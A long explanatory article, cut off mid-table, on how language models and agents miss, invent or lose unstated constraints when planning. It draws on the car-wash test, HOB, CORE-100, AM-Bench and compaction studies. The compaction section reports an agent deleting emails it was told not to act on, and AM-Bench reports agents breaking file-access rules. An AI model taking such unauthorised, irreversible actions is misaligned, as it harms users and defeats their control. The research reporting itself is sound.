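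Both cells on the right list two checkers because the truth check and the plan check need different ones. *PLUTO* (2026), a tool for planning how one spacecraft approaches another, divides the checking similarly. Software tests whether the trajectory satisfies each constraint as the agent coded it. The user then inspects the result to see whether the coded constraints match what they intended.

Code is usually the better choice for the plan check wherever somebody can write the rule down, even if the constraint is soft. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared coded checks with a model judge on 120 computer tasks. The coded checks agreed with human verdicts on 113 tasks, and the judge agreed on 95. The judge is more useful for constraints like "a relaxing pace", which nobody has a formula for.

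The top-right cell is the dangerous one because both simpler ways of sorting can fail there. U-Define would send the allergy to a model checker, which can show that the plan obeys the rule as written but not whether the guest meant peanuts or all nuts. Google's method would rely on the model's estimate of typical preferences, which could miss the allergy because most people don't have one.

A constraint can also move to a different cell, as an allergy does once it is recorded in a booking profile that the agent can open. Strictness changes too, often when people see a plan. In U-Define's first study, five participants changed a constraint from soft to hard only after a plan had failed to satisfy it. One MeetMate user kept saying that they wanted the earliest time when everyone was free, until they imagined being offered 5:30 p.m. after starting work at 7 a.m.

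A planner therefore has to work out who knows whether each constraint is true and how strict it is, and be ready to do so again. *Trip+* (2026), a test of travel agents that talk to the user, has rules for some of this. It treats a budget that the user states for the trip as a hard constraint, but not a budget range in the user's profile. The agent should look up any facts that its tools can settle. If a new hard constraint conflicts with an earlier one and the user hasn't said which matters more, the agent has to ask.

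## Why do models leave constraints out without saying so?

A planner can send a constraint to the right checker only if the constraint is on its list. Models sometimes leave out very obvious constraints, and the best-studied example is a question about washing a car.

### Walk or drive?

In February 2026, a Mastodon user told four chat assistants that they wanted to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home (Jo, 2026, *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*).

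Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, asked 53 models whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, and why. On a single run, 11 chose driving. Over ten more runs, only five models chose it every time, 33 never did, and 15 varied. The models that wrongly chose walking gave sensible reasons for walking a short distance, such as saving fuel.

Some right answers rested on poor reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar correctly recommended driving on the single run, but its reason was that walking burns calories and producing food to replace them pollutes. In all ten later runs, it made the same argument but recommended walking.

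People make this mistake too. When 10,000 people had to choose between driving and walking to a car wash to wash their car, 28.5% chose walking, though probably few of them would actually have done so.

In a later run by Opper, the company behind the test, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 said to drive, but GPT-5.5 still said to walk, as it did in another Opper run. A single run is weak evidence. The question was also famous by then, so some newer models may have seen the answer in their training data.

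### Moving the car wash

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested what the decision depends on by changing the distance. They used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because these let researchers read the exact probability that a model gives to each possible next word. The test has five steps:

1. Give the model the car-wash question, followed by the opening of a final answer, so that the decision comes next.
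2. Read the probabilities of "walk" and "drive".
3. Turn them into one score, s.
4. Repeat this at 14 distances from 10 m to 100 km, averaging over several phrasings.
5. Do the same for a trip to a coffee shop, as a control.

The score is

$$s = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive}) = \log \frac{p(\text{walk})}{p(\text{drive})}$$

The score is the log-odds of walking against driving, which is the natural logarithm of the probability of "walk" divided by the probability of "drive". A score of 0 means the two answers are equally likely. At +2.2, "walk" is about nine times as likely as "drive", and at −2.2 the reverse is true.

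For coffee, the score should start high and fall as the shop gets further away. If the constraint governed the decision, the car-wash curve would be flat and below zero, because the car has to be there at any distance. If the constraint were only one influence among several, the car-wash curve would look like the coffee curve moved down by a roughly constant amount δ:

$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta, \qquad \delta < 0$$

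All seven models produced the moved-down copy. The two curves correlated at 0.80 to 0.97, and the average shift ranged from −2.0 to −10.1.

| Model | Score at 10 m, car wash | Score at 10 m, coffee | Prefers driving to the car wash from | Prefers driving for coffee from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +12.8 | +26.7 | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +5.0 | +13.8 | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-14B | +11.8 | +17.8 | 500 m | 3 km |
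| Qwen3-32B | +4.9 | +8.4 | 2 km | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.4 | +6.1 | 1 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.7 | +4.6 | 3 km | Never |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.1 | +0.9 | 10 m | 500 m |

Qwen3-32B recommends walking to the car wash from one kilometre away, but driving from two. The constraint that the car must be there has some effect, since the model switches to driving at a shorter distance than it does for coffee, but it doesn't rule out walking. In planning terms, these models treated a hard constraint, which a plan must satisfy, as a soft one, which other factors can outweigh. When the short distance outweighs the constraint, the model answers "walk" without mentioning any reason to drive.

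GPT-OSS-120B was right at every distance, but its curve has the same falling shape. It hardly favours walking even for coffee 10 m away, so a small shift is enough to make it choose driving. Its advantage may also be fragile, since the same model chose driving in only one of ten runs in Wunderlich's test, which used different wording and asked for a reason.

In the sweep, the models answer without writing anything first, and some might do better if they could reason before deciding. Li and colleagues found the same pattern for trips to a petrol station and a tyre shop and built two broader tests, HOB and CORE-100, to cover other kinds of constraint.

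### Mentioning the problem and carrying on

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces SaliTrap, a test of 1,145 requests that nobody could fulfil, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, or buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. Each request includes numbers that invite a calculation. A model passes if it points out the problem and doesn't then produce a plan.

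The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases, and eight models did so in fewer than 30%. Models avoided it less often when a request contained more numbers.

These rates don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers selected items to make models fail. They tried each draft on a strong model, kept the natural-sounding ones it got wrong, and rewrote the ones it got right to hide the problem better. Every request in the test is also impossible, so the scores can't show whether a model that did well would raise false objections to ordinary requests.

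On 13% to 44% of the items, depending on the model, the response mentioned the problem but complied anyway. GLM-5.1 did this on 44.0% of items and avoided the trap on 27.1%. A careful reader could find the remark, so the omission isn't completely silent, but anyone who only follows the plan will miss it.

The researchers then took these responses from four of the models and asked again in different ways. When they removed the task and asked only about the relevant fact, all four models gave a sound answer more than 90% of the time. The framing of the task therefore seems to have kept the models from using what they knew. But the researchers only did this for responses that had already recognised the problem, so the result doesn't show what the models knew when they never mentioned it.

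### Four points of loss

A constraint can drop out at four points, and exposing the loss takes something different at each one.

| Point of loss | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Never thought of | The agent booking Samira's birthday dinner has no idea that she has stopped drinking | Asking someone who knows |
| Known but not recalled | A model that can explain how a car wash works tells its user to walk there | Asking the model about that constraint |
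| Listed but not carried into the plan | Claude listed driver fatigue for the Thanksgiving dinner, then gave Michael more driving | Comparing the plan with the list |
| Dropped in a revision | An agent summarises its work so far and leaves out an instruction to wait for approval | Comparing the new list with the old one |

When a model leaves out a constraint, its output doesn't show whether the model didn't know the constraint or knew it but didn't recall it. A follow-up question can distinguish the two. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times, with the car wash 100 metres away, and it never recommended driving. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner was walking, the model corrected itself 95% of the time. Jo acknowledges that this is a leading question, but it could only work if the model already knew that the car had to be at the car wash. Asking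 it also required someone to notice the missing constraint first.

Giving the model more facts helped less than making it state the goal. When the prompt included a role for the model and a user profile saying that the car was parked in the driveway, the model was right in 30% of runs. When the prompt instead asked for the situation, task, action and result to be written out before the answer, the model was right in 85% of runs, or 17 out of 20. In all 17, it had described the task as doing something with the car, such as getting it to the car wash. In the three failures, it had described the task as getting the person there. A model builds each answer on the text it has already written, so stating the goal first probably helps the constraint affect the decision, although these results come from only one question and one model.

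There is also some evidence from inside the models. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's internal activity whether an unstated constraint applied to a question. The probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, but its readings only weakly predicted the models' decisions. It may partly have detected differences in wording between questions with and without the constraint, which would make the models seem to know more than they did.

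A second experiment is harder to explain that way. The researchers copied internal activity from each model's run on a question that stated the constraint into its run on the same question without the constraint. This moved Qwen3-14B's log-odds by 6.4 towards the right answer but left GPT-OSS-20B's almost unchanged, so the two models may fail to use the constraint for different reasons.

Sometimes a model writes the constraint down and then ignores it. In Wunderlich's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense "if you need to drive the car into the car wash anyway" and then chose walking. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, the blogger chorrocks describes a similar case in which DeepSeek R1's reasoning reached "drive" but its answer was "walk". The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "knowing-doing gap" for a model that describes the right method but doesn't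 follow it. Models can also break constraints stated in the prompt. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models solving a sliding-tile puzzle, including GPT-5-Thinking, often repeated moves after the prompt told them not to.

The order in which a model writes its answer and its reasoning may be part of the cause. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same four-part instruction, and the model was right every time. Jo then put the instruction inside the prompt of a working interview-coaching program. That prompt is more than 60 lines long and tells the model to "lead with specifics". The model was then right in 0% of runs with one user profile and 30% with another. One response opened with "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly worked out that the car had to be there.

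Jo concludes that the longer prompt made the model commit to an answer before reasoning. That explanation fits this response, but no response with the profile that scored 0% identified the constraint. In most of those cases, it looks more like the model failed to recall it.

### What a summary loses

Revisions are a particular problem for long-running agents. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the history gets too long, many agents replace it with a summary written by a model, a process called compaction.

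In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and instructed it, "don't act until I tell you to". In all 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it received a scripted message to continue that didn't authorise any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the instruction was missing from the compaction summary.

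In broader tests, the summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. When the researchers had a separate program collect the instructions and attach them to the summary as a list, apart from the account of the work, more than 90% were kept.

*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports that after a model had summarised a long project conversation three times, more than half of the conversation's 20 constraints were gone. One of the lost constraints was a limit of seven retries, which the team had chosen after an earlier failure. The model went back to default values without expressing any doubt. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that nobody can detect such errors from the summary alone.

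The users in these tests had stated their constraints. Unstated constraints are presumably easier to lose, because an agent that inferred one may have recorded it only in the notes that the summary replaces.

### Why silent omission is riskier than a visible error

If a museum's closing time is missing from the constraint list, a plan with a visit that is too late passes every check, and the traveller gets the same confirmation as for a good plan. If the closing time were listed, the plan check would catch the late visit and the planner could fix it.

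Even perfect plan checks don't help with this. Suppose everything on the constraint list C is correct, and R is again the set of conditions that the plan must meet. If the missing constraints are independent of each other, then

$$P(\text{acceptable} \mid \text{all plan checks pass}) = \prod_{i \in R \setminus C} q_i$$

Here R∖C is the set of constraints missing from the list, and q_i is the chance that the plan satisfies constraint i by luck. If two constraints are missing and a plan has an even chance of meeting each, a quarter of the plans that pass are acceptable. In the inbox experiment, 75 of the 100 summaries left out the instruction, and the agent still deleted nothing in 47 of those 75 sessions, so q was about 0.63.

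In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared what happens when different kinds of information are missing. They adapted 48 computer tasks and ran them with five models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, in four agent programs. They scored whether each agent finished the task and whether it followed the task's rules, such as which files it could open.

| What the request leaves out | Finished the task | Kept to the rules |
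|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% |
| Context, such as which data to use | 21.0% | 91.9% |
| The rules | 77.5% | 4.7% |

When the goal or the context was missing, most agents failed to finish, which a user would notice. When the rules were missing, agents finished as often as they did with nothing missing, but no run both finished the task and followed the rules. Agents rarely asked about the rules, and Huang and colleagues estimate that compliance would have risen only to 9.4% if users had answered every question the agents asked.

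The 4.7% probably overstates how careless the agents were, since some of the missing rules may have been impossible to guess. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter designed their scenarios so that an agent could discover the hidden requirement by looking around, but the best model still failed more than half of them. *π-Bench* (2026), a test of personal assistants, found that agents often answered the visible request plausibly but left unstated requirements unresolved until the user supplied them.

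The harm depends on when someone notices the omission. Someone who walks to the car wash will notice within a minute and can go back for the car. Samira's colleagues would find out at the table. Wang and colleagues based their inbox experiment on a reported incident in which an agent deleted emails, which may be impossible to undo. The user in that case could at least point to the instruction that the agent broke. If the user never stated the constraint, the agent's record will show a task completed as requested.

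## How accurate and complete are the constraint lists that models write?

Two numbers describe the quality of a constraint list. Precision is the share of the listed constraints that are real, and recall is the share of the real constraints that the list contains. If C is the list and R is the set of conditions that an acceptable plan must meet, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|C \cap R|}{|C|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|C \cap R|}{|R|}$$

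where C ∩ R is the set of constraints that are in both, and the bars mean "the number of".

The agent that booked Samira's birthday dinner listed five constraints and got three of them right, so its precision was 60%. A correct list would have had at least five entries: Thursday at seven, nine seats, £40 a head, a restaurant open that evening, and somewhere pleasant for a guest who doesn't drink. The agent listed three of those, so its recall was at most 60%.

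False constraints lower precision, and silent omissions lower recall. Anyone with enough time can measure precision by checking whether each entry is true. Measuring recall requires knowing R, so researchers can usually measure it only in tests where they fixed R beforehand. Both measures also weight every constraint equally, so a list that omits a nut allergy scores the same as one that omits a preference for a window table.

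Few studies measure how accurate or complete a model's constraint list is. Most score the model's plans, decisions or actions, which are only indirect evidence about the list. In *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026), Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash received feedback on their drafts and captured every stated requirement for 84% and 86% of 50 trips, respectively, but their final plans passed 16% and 90% of the time. The pass rates alone would wrongly suggest that Qwen3-4B's lists were much worse.

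### Lists with an answer key

Some of the most direct evidence comes from planning domains, which are formal descriptions of the actions available to a planner, often written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the changes it makes. For example, a robot can put down a block only if it is holding the block, and its hand is empty afterwards. Preconditions resemble implicit constraints, because someone who asks a robot to tidy up the blocks won't mention them.

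In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write the preconditions and effects of 41 actions from short descriptions, which produced more than 400 conditions. They ran the whole process twice because GPT-4 could miss a precondition the first time. For instance, it might overlook that furniture can be opened until it had written the action for opening it.

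A syntax checker checked the planning domains for formal errors, and human experts checked them for factual ones, such as missing effects. GPT-4 could correct all the errors with this feedback, and the corrected domains were good enough to solve 48 planning tasks. But the experts had to find the factual errors, which is the harder part of a completeness check.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Text2World*, scored such lists without any expert corrections. Models received a description of each of 101 domains, including its actions and vocabulary, but the descriptions deliberately left out the preconditions and effects. The score was F1, which combines precision P and recall Rec:

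$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times P \times \text{Rec}}{P + \text{Rec}}$$

F1 is high only if both are high. A list with 90% precision and 40% recall scores about 55%.

The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored below 60% on both preconditions and effects when it had no chance to correct its errors. The researchers examined the errors by hand and found that most left out something essential, so low recall was probably the main problem. Newer models would presumably score higher. The scores may be a little too low, since there can be more than one good way to write a domain and each answer key contains only one.

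Hu and colleagues also tested whether a language model could find the errors in domains that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written. Cohen's kappa between the model's verdicts and those of human annotators was 0.10, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A model that judges this poorly is not much use for finding gaps in another model's list.

*LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) measures how well models repair flawed domains. In one domain, a Mistral model's repair had a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.10, so its changes were correct but it missed most of the changes needed. In another, GPT-OSS-120B's repair passed every test despite a recall of 0.75. The pass rate doesn't show whether the missing changes were unnecessary or the tests didn't cover them.

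### Stated and unstated travel constraints

Models are much better at listing the constraints a traveller states. Zhang, Ye and colleagues, in *Mind the Gap to Trustworthy LLM Agents*, asked two models to extract the stated constraints from TravelPlanner requests. GPT-4o was 99.89% accurate and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp 99.78%. Both made errors when a traveller asked for rooms that were not shared and also for private rooms, which mean the same thing.

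These constraints all belonged to a few predefined types. Another test, ChinaTravel, includes open-ended requests written by people, with needs such as "local dishes" that don't fit a fixed set of categories. The ChinaTravel paper describes these requests as extremely challenging.

Some of the same researchers then tested constraint extraction separately from four other skills: using tools, generating a plan, finding errors and correcting them. Their May 2026 paper gave models correct inputs at each stage, so a mistake in one couldn't affect the next, according to gentic.news' *LLMs Fail at Implicit Travel Constraints, New Benchmark Shows*. Models were good at extracting explicit constraints but poor at inferring implicit ones. The news item is AI-generated and gives no scores, so it is evidence that models are worse at implicit constraints, but not of how much worse.

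Models list some kinds of constraints more reliably than others, even when users state them. In the context compaction tests by Wang and colleagues, the separate list of users' side instructions kept 97.1% of preferences but only 88.2% of constraints on actions. Constraints on actions matter more for safety, since an agent that forgets "don't delete anything yet" can do more damage than one that forgets a preferred tone.

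### HOB: one hidden constraint at a time

Researchers have mostly studied how often models miss unstated constraints in everyday questions by looking at the models' decisions. Li and colleagues, who found that distance could outweigh the need to have the car at the car wash, also built the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB). Its questions set an obvious consideration, such as a short distance or a low price, against a hidden constraint. The model doesn't list constraints, but if it recommends driving to the car wash, it has presumably taken the need for the car into account.

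The constraints are of five kinds: presence (something must be at the destination), capability (the chosen means must be able to do the job), validity (a precondition must hold), scope (the service must offer what the user needs), and procedural (the user must not miss a step or a time window).

Li and colleagues ran each of HOB's 500 prompts ten times on each of 14 models. Accuracy on the 142 basic questions with a hidden constraint averaged 84.2%, and ranged from 70.6% for GPT-OSS-120B to 93.5% for Kimi K2.5.

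Accuracy was 61.5% on constraints that require an object to be present, compared with 81.7% to 93.3% on the other kinds. These constraints were the hardest for 12 of the 14 models. GPT-5.4 got 60.6% of them right and Llama 4 Scout got 29.4%. Accuracy also rose as the misleading cue became weaker, from a mean of 70.0% to 84.3% on 19 scenarios with three versions each.

An accuracy of 84.2% sounds fairly good, but a plan can depend on many unstated constraints. If ten mattered and a model had an independent 84.2% chance of noticing each, the chance that it noticed all ten would be

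$$0.842^{10} \approx 0.18$$

or 18%. This is probably too pessimistic for an ordinary plan, because HOB pairs every constraint with a reason to ignore it.

HOB also includes 141 questions rewritten to remove the constraint. Accuracy fell for 11 of the 14 models, to an average of 73.9%. The models may therefore have answered some of the original questions correctly because they tend to choose the cautious option. But the rewrites often changed more than the constraint, so HOB's results can't establish this.

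### Why a perfect score can hide false constraints

A program that answers "drive" to every question about whether to walk or drive would get full marks on a test that contains only cases where the constraint applies, such as taking a car to be washed. The test would expose the program's mistake only if it also included cases where walking is fine, such as going to the car wash to buy a gift card.

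Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios, to catch this. Each scenario has one version in which the constraint applies and another in which a small edit removes it. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. Five people rated each version, and the researchers kept a scenario only if at least four of them agreed on the right action for each version and the edit reversed that action.

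Let p_A be the probability that a model chooses the action the constraint calls for when the constraint applies, and p_R the probability that it chooses the same action after the constraint has gone. An ideal model has p_A = 1 and p_R = 0. A model that ignores the constraint chooses the action equally often in both versions, so p_A = p_R. Subtracting one from the other gives a score called selectivity:

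$$S = p_A - p_R$$

S is 1 for the ideal model and 0 for any model that ignores the constraint. The program that always says "drive" gets 1 − 1 = 0. For Claude Opus 4.6 and the human raters, the sums are

$$S_{\text{Opus}} = 1.00 - 0.18 = 0.82, \qquad S_{\text{human}} = 0.965 - 0.098 = 0.867$$

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint often enough to lower its rounded score, but it applied constraints that weren't there in 18% of cases. The full results, calculated from seven answers per question, are:

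| | Constraint applies: chose the action it calls for (p_A) | Constraint removed: still chose that action (p_R) | Selectivity (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 |
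| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |

Every model applied constraints that didn't exist more often than it missed real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on cases with a real constraint, but fourth among the models on selectivity. The human score is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same people's ratings to choose the scenarios.

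The size of the distortion follows from the definitions. A fair accuracy score would average the two versions:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p_A + (1 - p_R)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + S)$$

Subtracting this from p_A leaves

$$p_A - \text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p_R - (1 - p_A)\big)$$

which is half the difference between the rate of false constraints and the rate of missed ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, that is half of 0.18, so its perfect score overstates its balanced accuracy by nine percentage points.

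These rates also give a rough idea of precision. Suppose that choosing the constrained action means the model has put the constraint on its list, and that a share π of the constraints it considers really apply. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\, p_A}{\pi\, p_A + (1 - \pi)\, p_R}$$

If half of the constraints under consideration apply, Claude Opus 4.6's precision is about 85%. If only one in ten applies, its precision falls to 38%, and the human raters' is only about 52%. CORE-100's scenarios without a constraint closely resemble those with it, so false constraints are probably rarer in everyday planning. But if a planner considers hundreds of possible problems, most won't occur, and even a modest error rate could fill its list with false constraints.

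Models still miss constraints. Across the ten models, p_A was 0.73 for presence constraints and at least 0.92 for the other kinds. When the question was whether to walk or drive across the street to get new tyres put on a car, the models gave the correct answer, to drive, only 46% of the time on average.

### A judge that enforces the constraint

Researchers often use a second language model to grade answers, and often tell it what each question tests. Li and colleagues found that this kind of grading can be badly wrong when the constraint being tested doesn't apply.

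GPT-5.4 graded a sample of 480 CORE-100 answers in two set-ups. In one, it received only the question, the correct answer and the response to be graded, and it graded all 480 correctly. In the other, its instructions also included the constraint from the original scenario, such as "drive-through requires a vehicle". It still correctly graded all 360 answers where the constraint applied, but only 25 of the 120 where the constraint no longer applied. Of those 120 answers, 96 were correct, and it marked 95 of them as wrong.

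The judge seems to have treated the constraint as a rule to enforce. If the question no longer requires a vehicle, "walk" is a good answer, but it breaks the rule in the judge's instructions. A judge like this would count false constraints as successes and penalise a model for avoiding them.

A model that checks a plan against a constraint list may enforce constraints that are wrong. If the list includes a mistaken rule that Samira's dinner must be vegetarian, the model will probably reject a good steakhouse. The constraints therefore have to be checked for accuracy before the plan is checked, or at least checked against something other than the same list.

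### Does writing a list first help?

One possible remedy for missed constraints is to have the model list the conditions before it answers. Jo had success with a related prompt on the car-wash question, but it helped little on CORE-100.

Li and colleagues told four models to list the conditions necessary for the goal before choosing. Selectivity changed by between −0.044 and +0.027. GPT-5.4 had the largest drop, because the list left its accuracy on real constraints almost unchanged but led it to apply more false ones. They also tried asking the models to think step by step or to break the goal into parts. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model produced a statistically reliable improvement, a gain of 0.041 for DeepSeek R1 when it broke down the goal.

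On HOB, the same listing prompt raised the share of questions that GPT-5.4 got right all ten times from 65.8% to 74.8%. Llama 4 Scout's overall score also rose, but only because it did better on questions without a constraint. Its score on questions with one fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

One prompt asked models to imagine that the most prominent thing in the question was unavailable. It lowered DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53, almost entirely because the model began to apply constraints that weren't there. Asking a model to imagine what could go wrong may lengthen its list of constraints without improving it.

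Giving a model the right constraint is more useful than telling it to list constraints. When the researchers added a clause stating the prerequisite, Llama 4 Scout chose correctly 16 percentage points more often than when they added an irrelevant clause of similar length. The gain was at most seven points for the seven models that already seldom missed constraints. A correct entry can therefore help, but telling a model to write a list doesn't reliably produce one.

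### Evidence that models supply useful constraints

The results look better when the starting point is a planner with no common sense. An early paper, *Human-Centered Planning* (Li, Kamra and colleagues, 2023), compared LLMPlan, which uses a language model to schedule a person's day, with a symbolic planner that follows only the constraints it receives. In one schedule, the symbolic planner satisfied every stated constraint but put lunch at 8:30 a.m. and dinner at 10:30 a.m.

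The researchers then had GPT-3.5 suggest extra constraints for the symbolic planner, such as sensible times for meals. They scored the schedules against their own list of ordinary expectations about timing and length:

| Share of expectations violated | Without the model's constraints | With the model's constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end times, 100 invented users | 34.4% | 12.3% |
| Start and end times, 40 real users | 35.8% | 15.7% |
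| Length of activities, 100 invented users | 24.4% | 25.9% |
| Length of activities, 40 real users | 13.3% | 15.7% |

The model's constraints prevented more than half of the timing violations but didn't help with durations. Adding them lowered the planner's average score on stated constraints by less than one percentage point. This is good evidence that even a 2023 model could identify when people usually eat dinner. It is weaker evidence that those times suit any particular person, since somebody who works nights might prefer dinner at 10:30 a.m.

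In *LRPLAN*, Karthikeyan, Dehlan and colleagues had models work out the unstated rules of a task from examples. Their system, LRPlan, first plans ten trips from TravelPlanner and is told only whether each plan passed or failed. Models then look for patterns in the results, turn them into rules, and use the rules to plan new trips. One rule was to avoid mixing self-driving with other forms of transport, which is close to a constraint that TravelPlanner checks but never states to the user.

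Using GPT-4o and o3-mini together, LRPlan produced plans that passed every check for 17.8% of 180 trips, compared with 3.9% for GPT-4o alone and 8.3% for o3-mini alone. Leaving out the step that writes the rules lowered LRPlan's result to 16.1%, which is only three fewer trips. The written rules mattered more on a set of household, cooking and laboratory tasks, where leaving them out reduced the share of fully completed problems from 74.6% to 60.3%.

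LRPlan also didn't always follow its own rules. Some of its itineraries still combined self-driving with flights, and its most common error was booking a place for fewer nights than the minimum stay.

### Agents that didn't look

HOB and CORE-100 put all the necessary facts in the question, but an agent can often discover a constraint by inspecting its environment before it acts. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, February 2026) tested this using simulated iPhones.

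In one of the 205 scenarios, a user wants to share a colleague's AirPods so that each of them can listen to a podcast through one earbud. Connecting the AirPods does what the user asked. But the phone is set to play different sound in each ear and to favour one side, so the agent also has to switch to mono and centre the balance. The request mentions neither setting, but an agent can find both by opening the audio settings.

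GPT-5.2-pro had the best score for meeting every requirement in a scenario, at 48.3%. On average, it met 72.7% of a scenario's individual requirements. The 72.7% is closer to a measure of recall, although some of the requirements come straight from the request.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 attempts that met only some of the requirements, even though the agent could have found what it needed. Agents often acted on what they could see at the start, without checking the calendar or the existing settings. Others turned on a feature but not the settings it depended on, or changed something without considering whether the change should be temporary.

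Giving the models more time to think made little difference. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 improved by about 1.5 percentage points, and the others didn't improve or got slightly worse. That makes sense if the missing fact is a phone setting in a menu that the agent never opened, because the agent can't discover the setting by thinking longer.

The agents also could not ask the user a question such as "Can you both hear it?", which a person in the same position might well have asked. Like the selection of difficult scenarios, this probably makes the agents look worse in the test than they are in ordinary use.

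### Estimating what two lists have missed

Outside a test, nobody can calculate recall directly, but comparing two lists sometimes makes it possible to estimate the size of R. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way, and software engineers estimate how many faults two inspectors missed in a program.

Suppose two people separately list constraints for Priya's weekend by the sea, and a truth check removes the false ones. The first list has n₁ constraints, the second has n₂, and m constraints are on both. If N constraints matter in total, the first person found a share n₁/N of them. If the lists are independent, the first person should also have found about that share of the second person's constraints, which is m/n₂. Therefore

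$$\frac{m}{n_2} \approx \frac{n_1}{N} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If one list has 12 constraints, the other has 10, and 6 are on both, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the lists contain 16 different constraints, so about four are probably missing from both.

The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. If only five constraints matched, the estimate would rise to 24, so someone has to decide carefully whether "leave time for bags" and "allow 30 minutes at the luggage belt" are the same constraint.

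A more serious problem is that two language models are unlikely to be independent. Suppose that 30 constraints matter for the weekend. Twenty are the sort of thing a model might think of, such as tide times and parking, and each model has an 80% chance of listing each one. The other ten are known only to the friends, such as Tom's knee, and neither model can list them. On average each model lists 16 constraints, and the lists share 20 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 12.8. The estimate is

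$$N \approx \frac{16 \times 16}{12.8} = 20$$

The formula correctly estimated how many constraints models can produce, but that isn't the number Priya needs. The lists together contain about 19 constraints, so only one appears to be missing, when 11 are.

The bias doesn't require constraints that are impossible for both models. It is enough that the ones that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. Let a and b be a constraint's chances of being on the first and second lists, and let ā and b̄ be their averages over all the constraints. With enough constraints, the estimate comes out at roughly

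$$N_{\text{est}} \approx N \times \frac{\bar a\, \bar b}{\bar a\, \bar b + \operatorname{cov}(a, b)}$$

where cov(a, b), the covariance, is positive when the two chances tend to rise and fall together. A positive covariance makes the estimate too low.

The bias is probably positive. Presence constraints were the hardest kind for 12 of the 14 models in HOB, which came from several companies. In the TREK travel test, Qi and colleagues found that missing travellers' unstated needs was one of the two most common failures for all 15 agents. These results are for kinds of constraint, not individual constraints, so they indicate the direction of the bias but not its size.

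Debate between copies of one model doesn't seem to help either. When Karthikeyan and colleagues tried it with GPT-4o on travel plans, 7.8% of the plans met all the unstated commonsense constraints, compared with 29.4% when the same model wrote each plan in a single call.

A list from one of Priya's friends would add much more than a second model's list. Suppose the friend lists all ten private constraints and four of the other 20. The expected overlap with one model's list is 3.2, so the formula gives 16 × 14 / 3.2 = 70, far above the true total of 30. But the two lists together contain about 27 of the 30 constraints, eight more than the lists from two models.

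## How can a planner draw unstated constraints out of people?

Priya's friends know about Tom's knee and about Dan and Lucy's quarrel, but none of them will list these constraints unless asked. Even then they may leave out something important, because people often find it easier to notice that a plan goes against a preference than to state the preference beforehand.

Planners mostly use four methods of elicitation:

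| Method | What the agent might send Priya | What it costs her | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | "Is there anything I should know about the group?" | One message, but she has to do the thinking | Whatever she doesn't think of at that moment |
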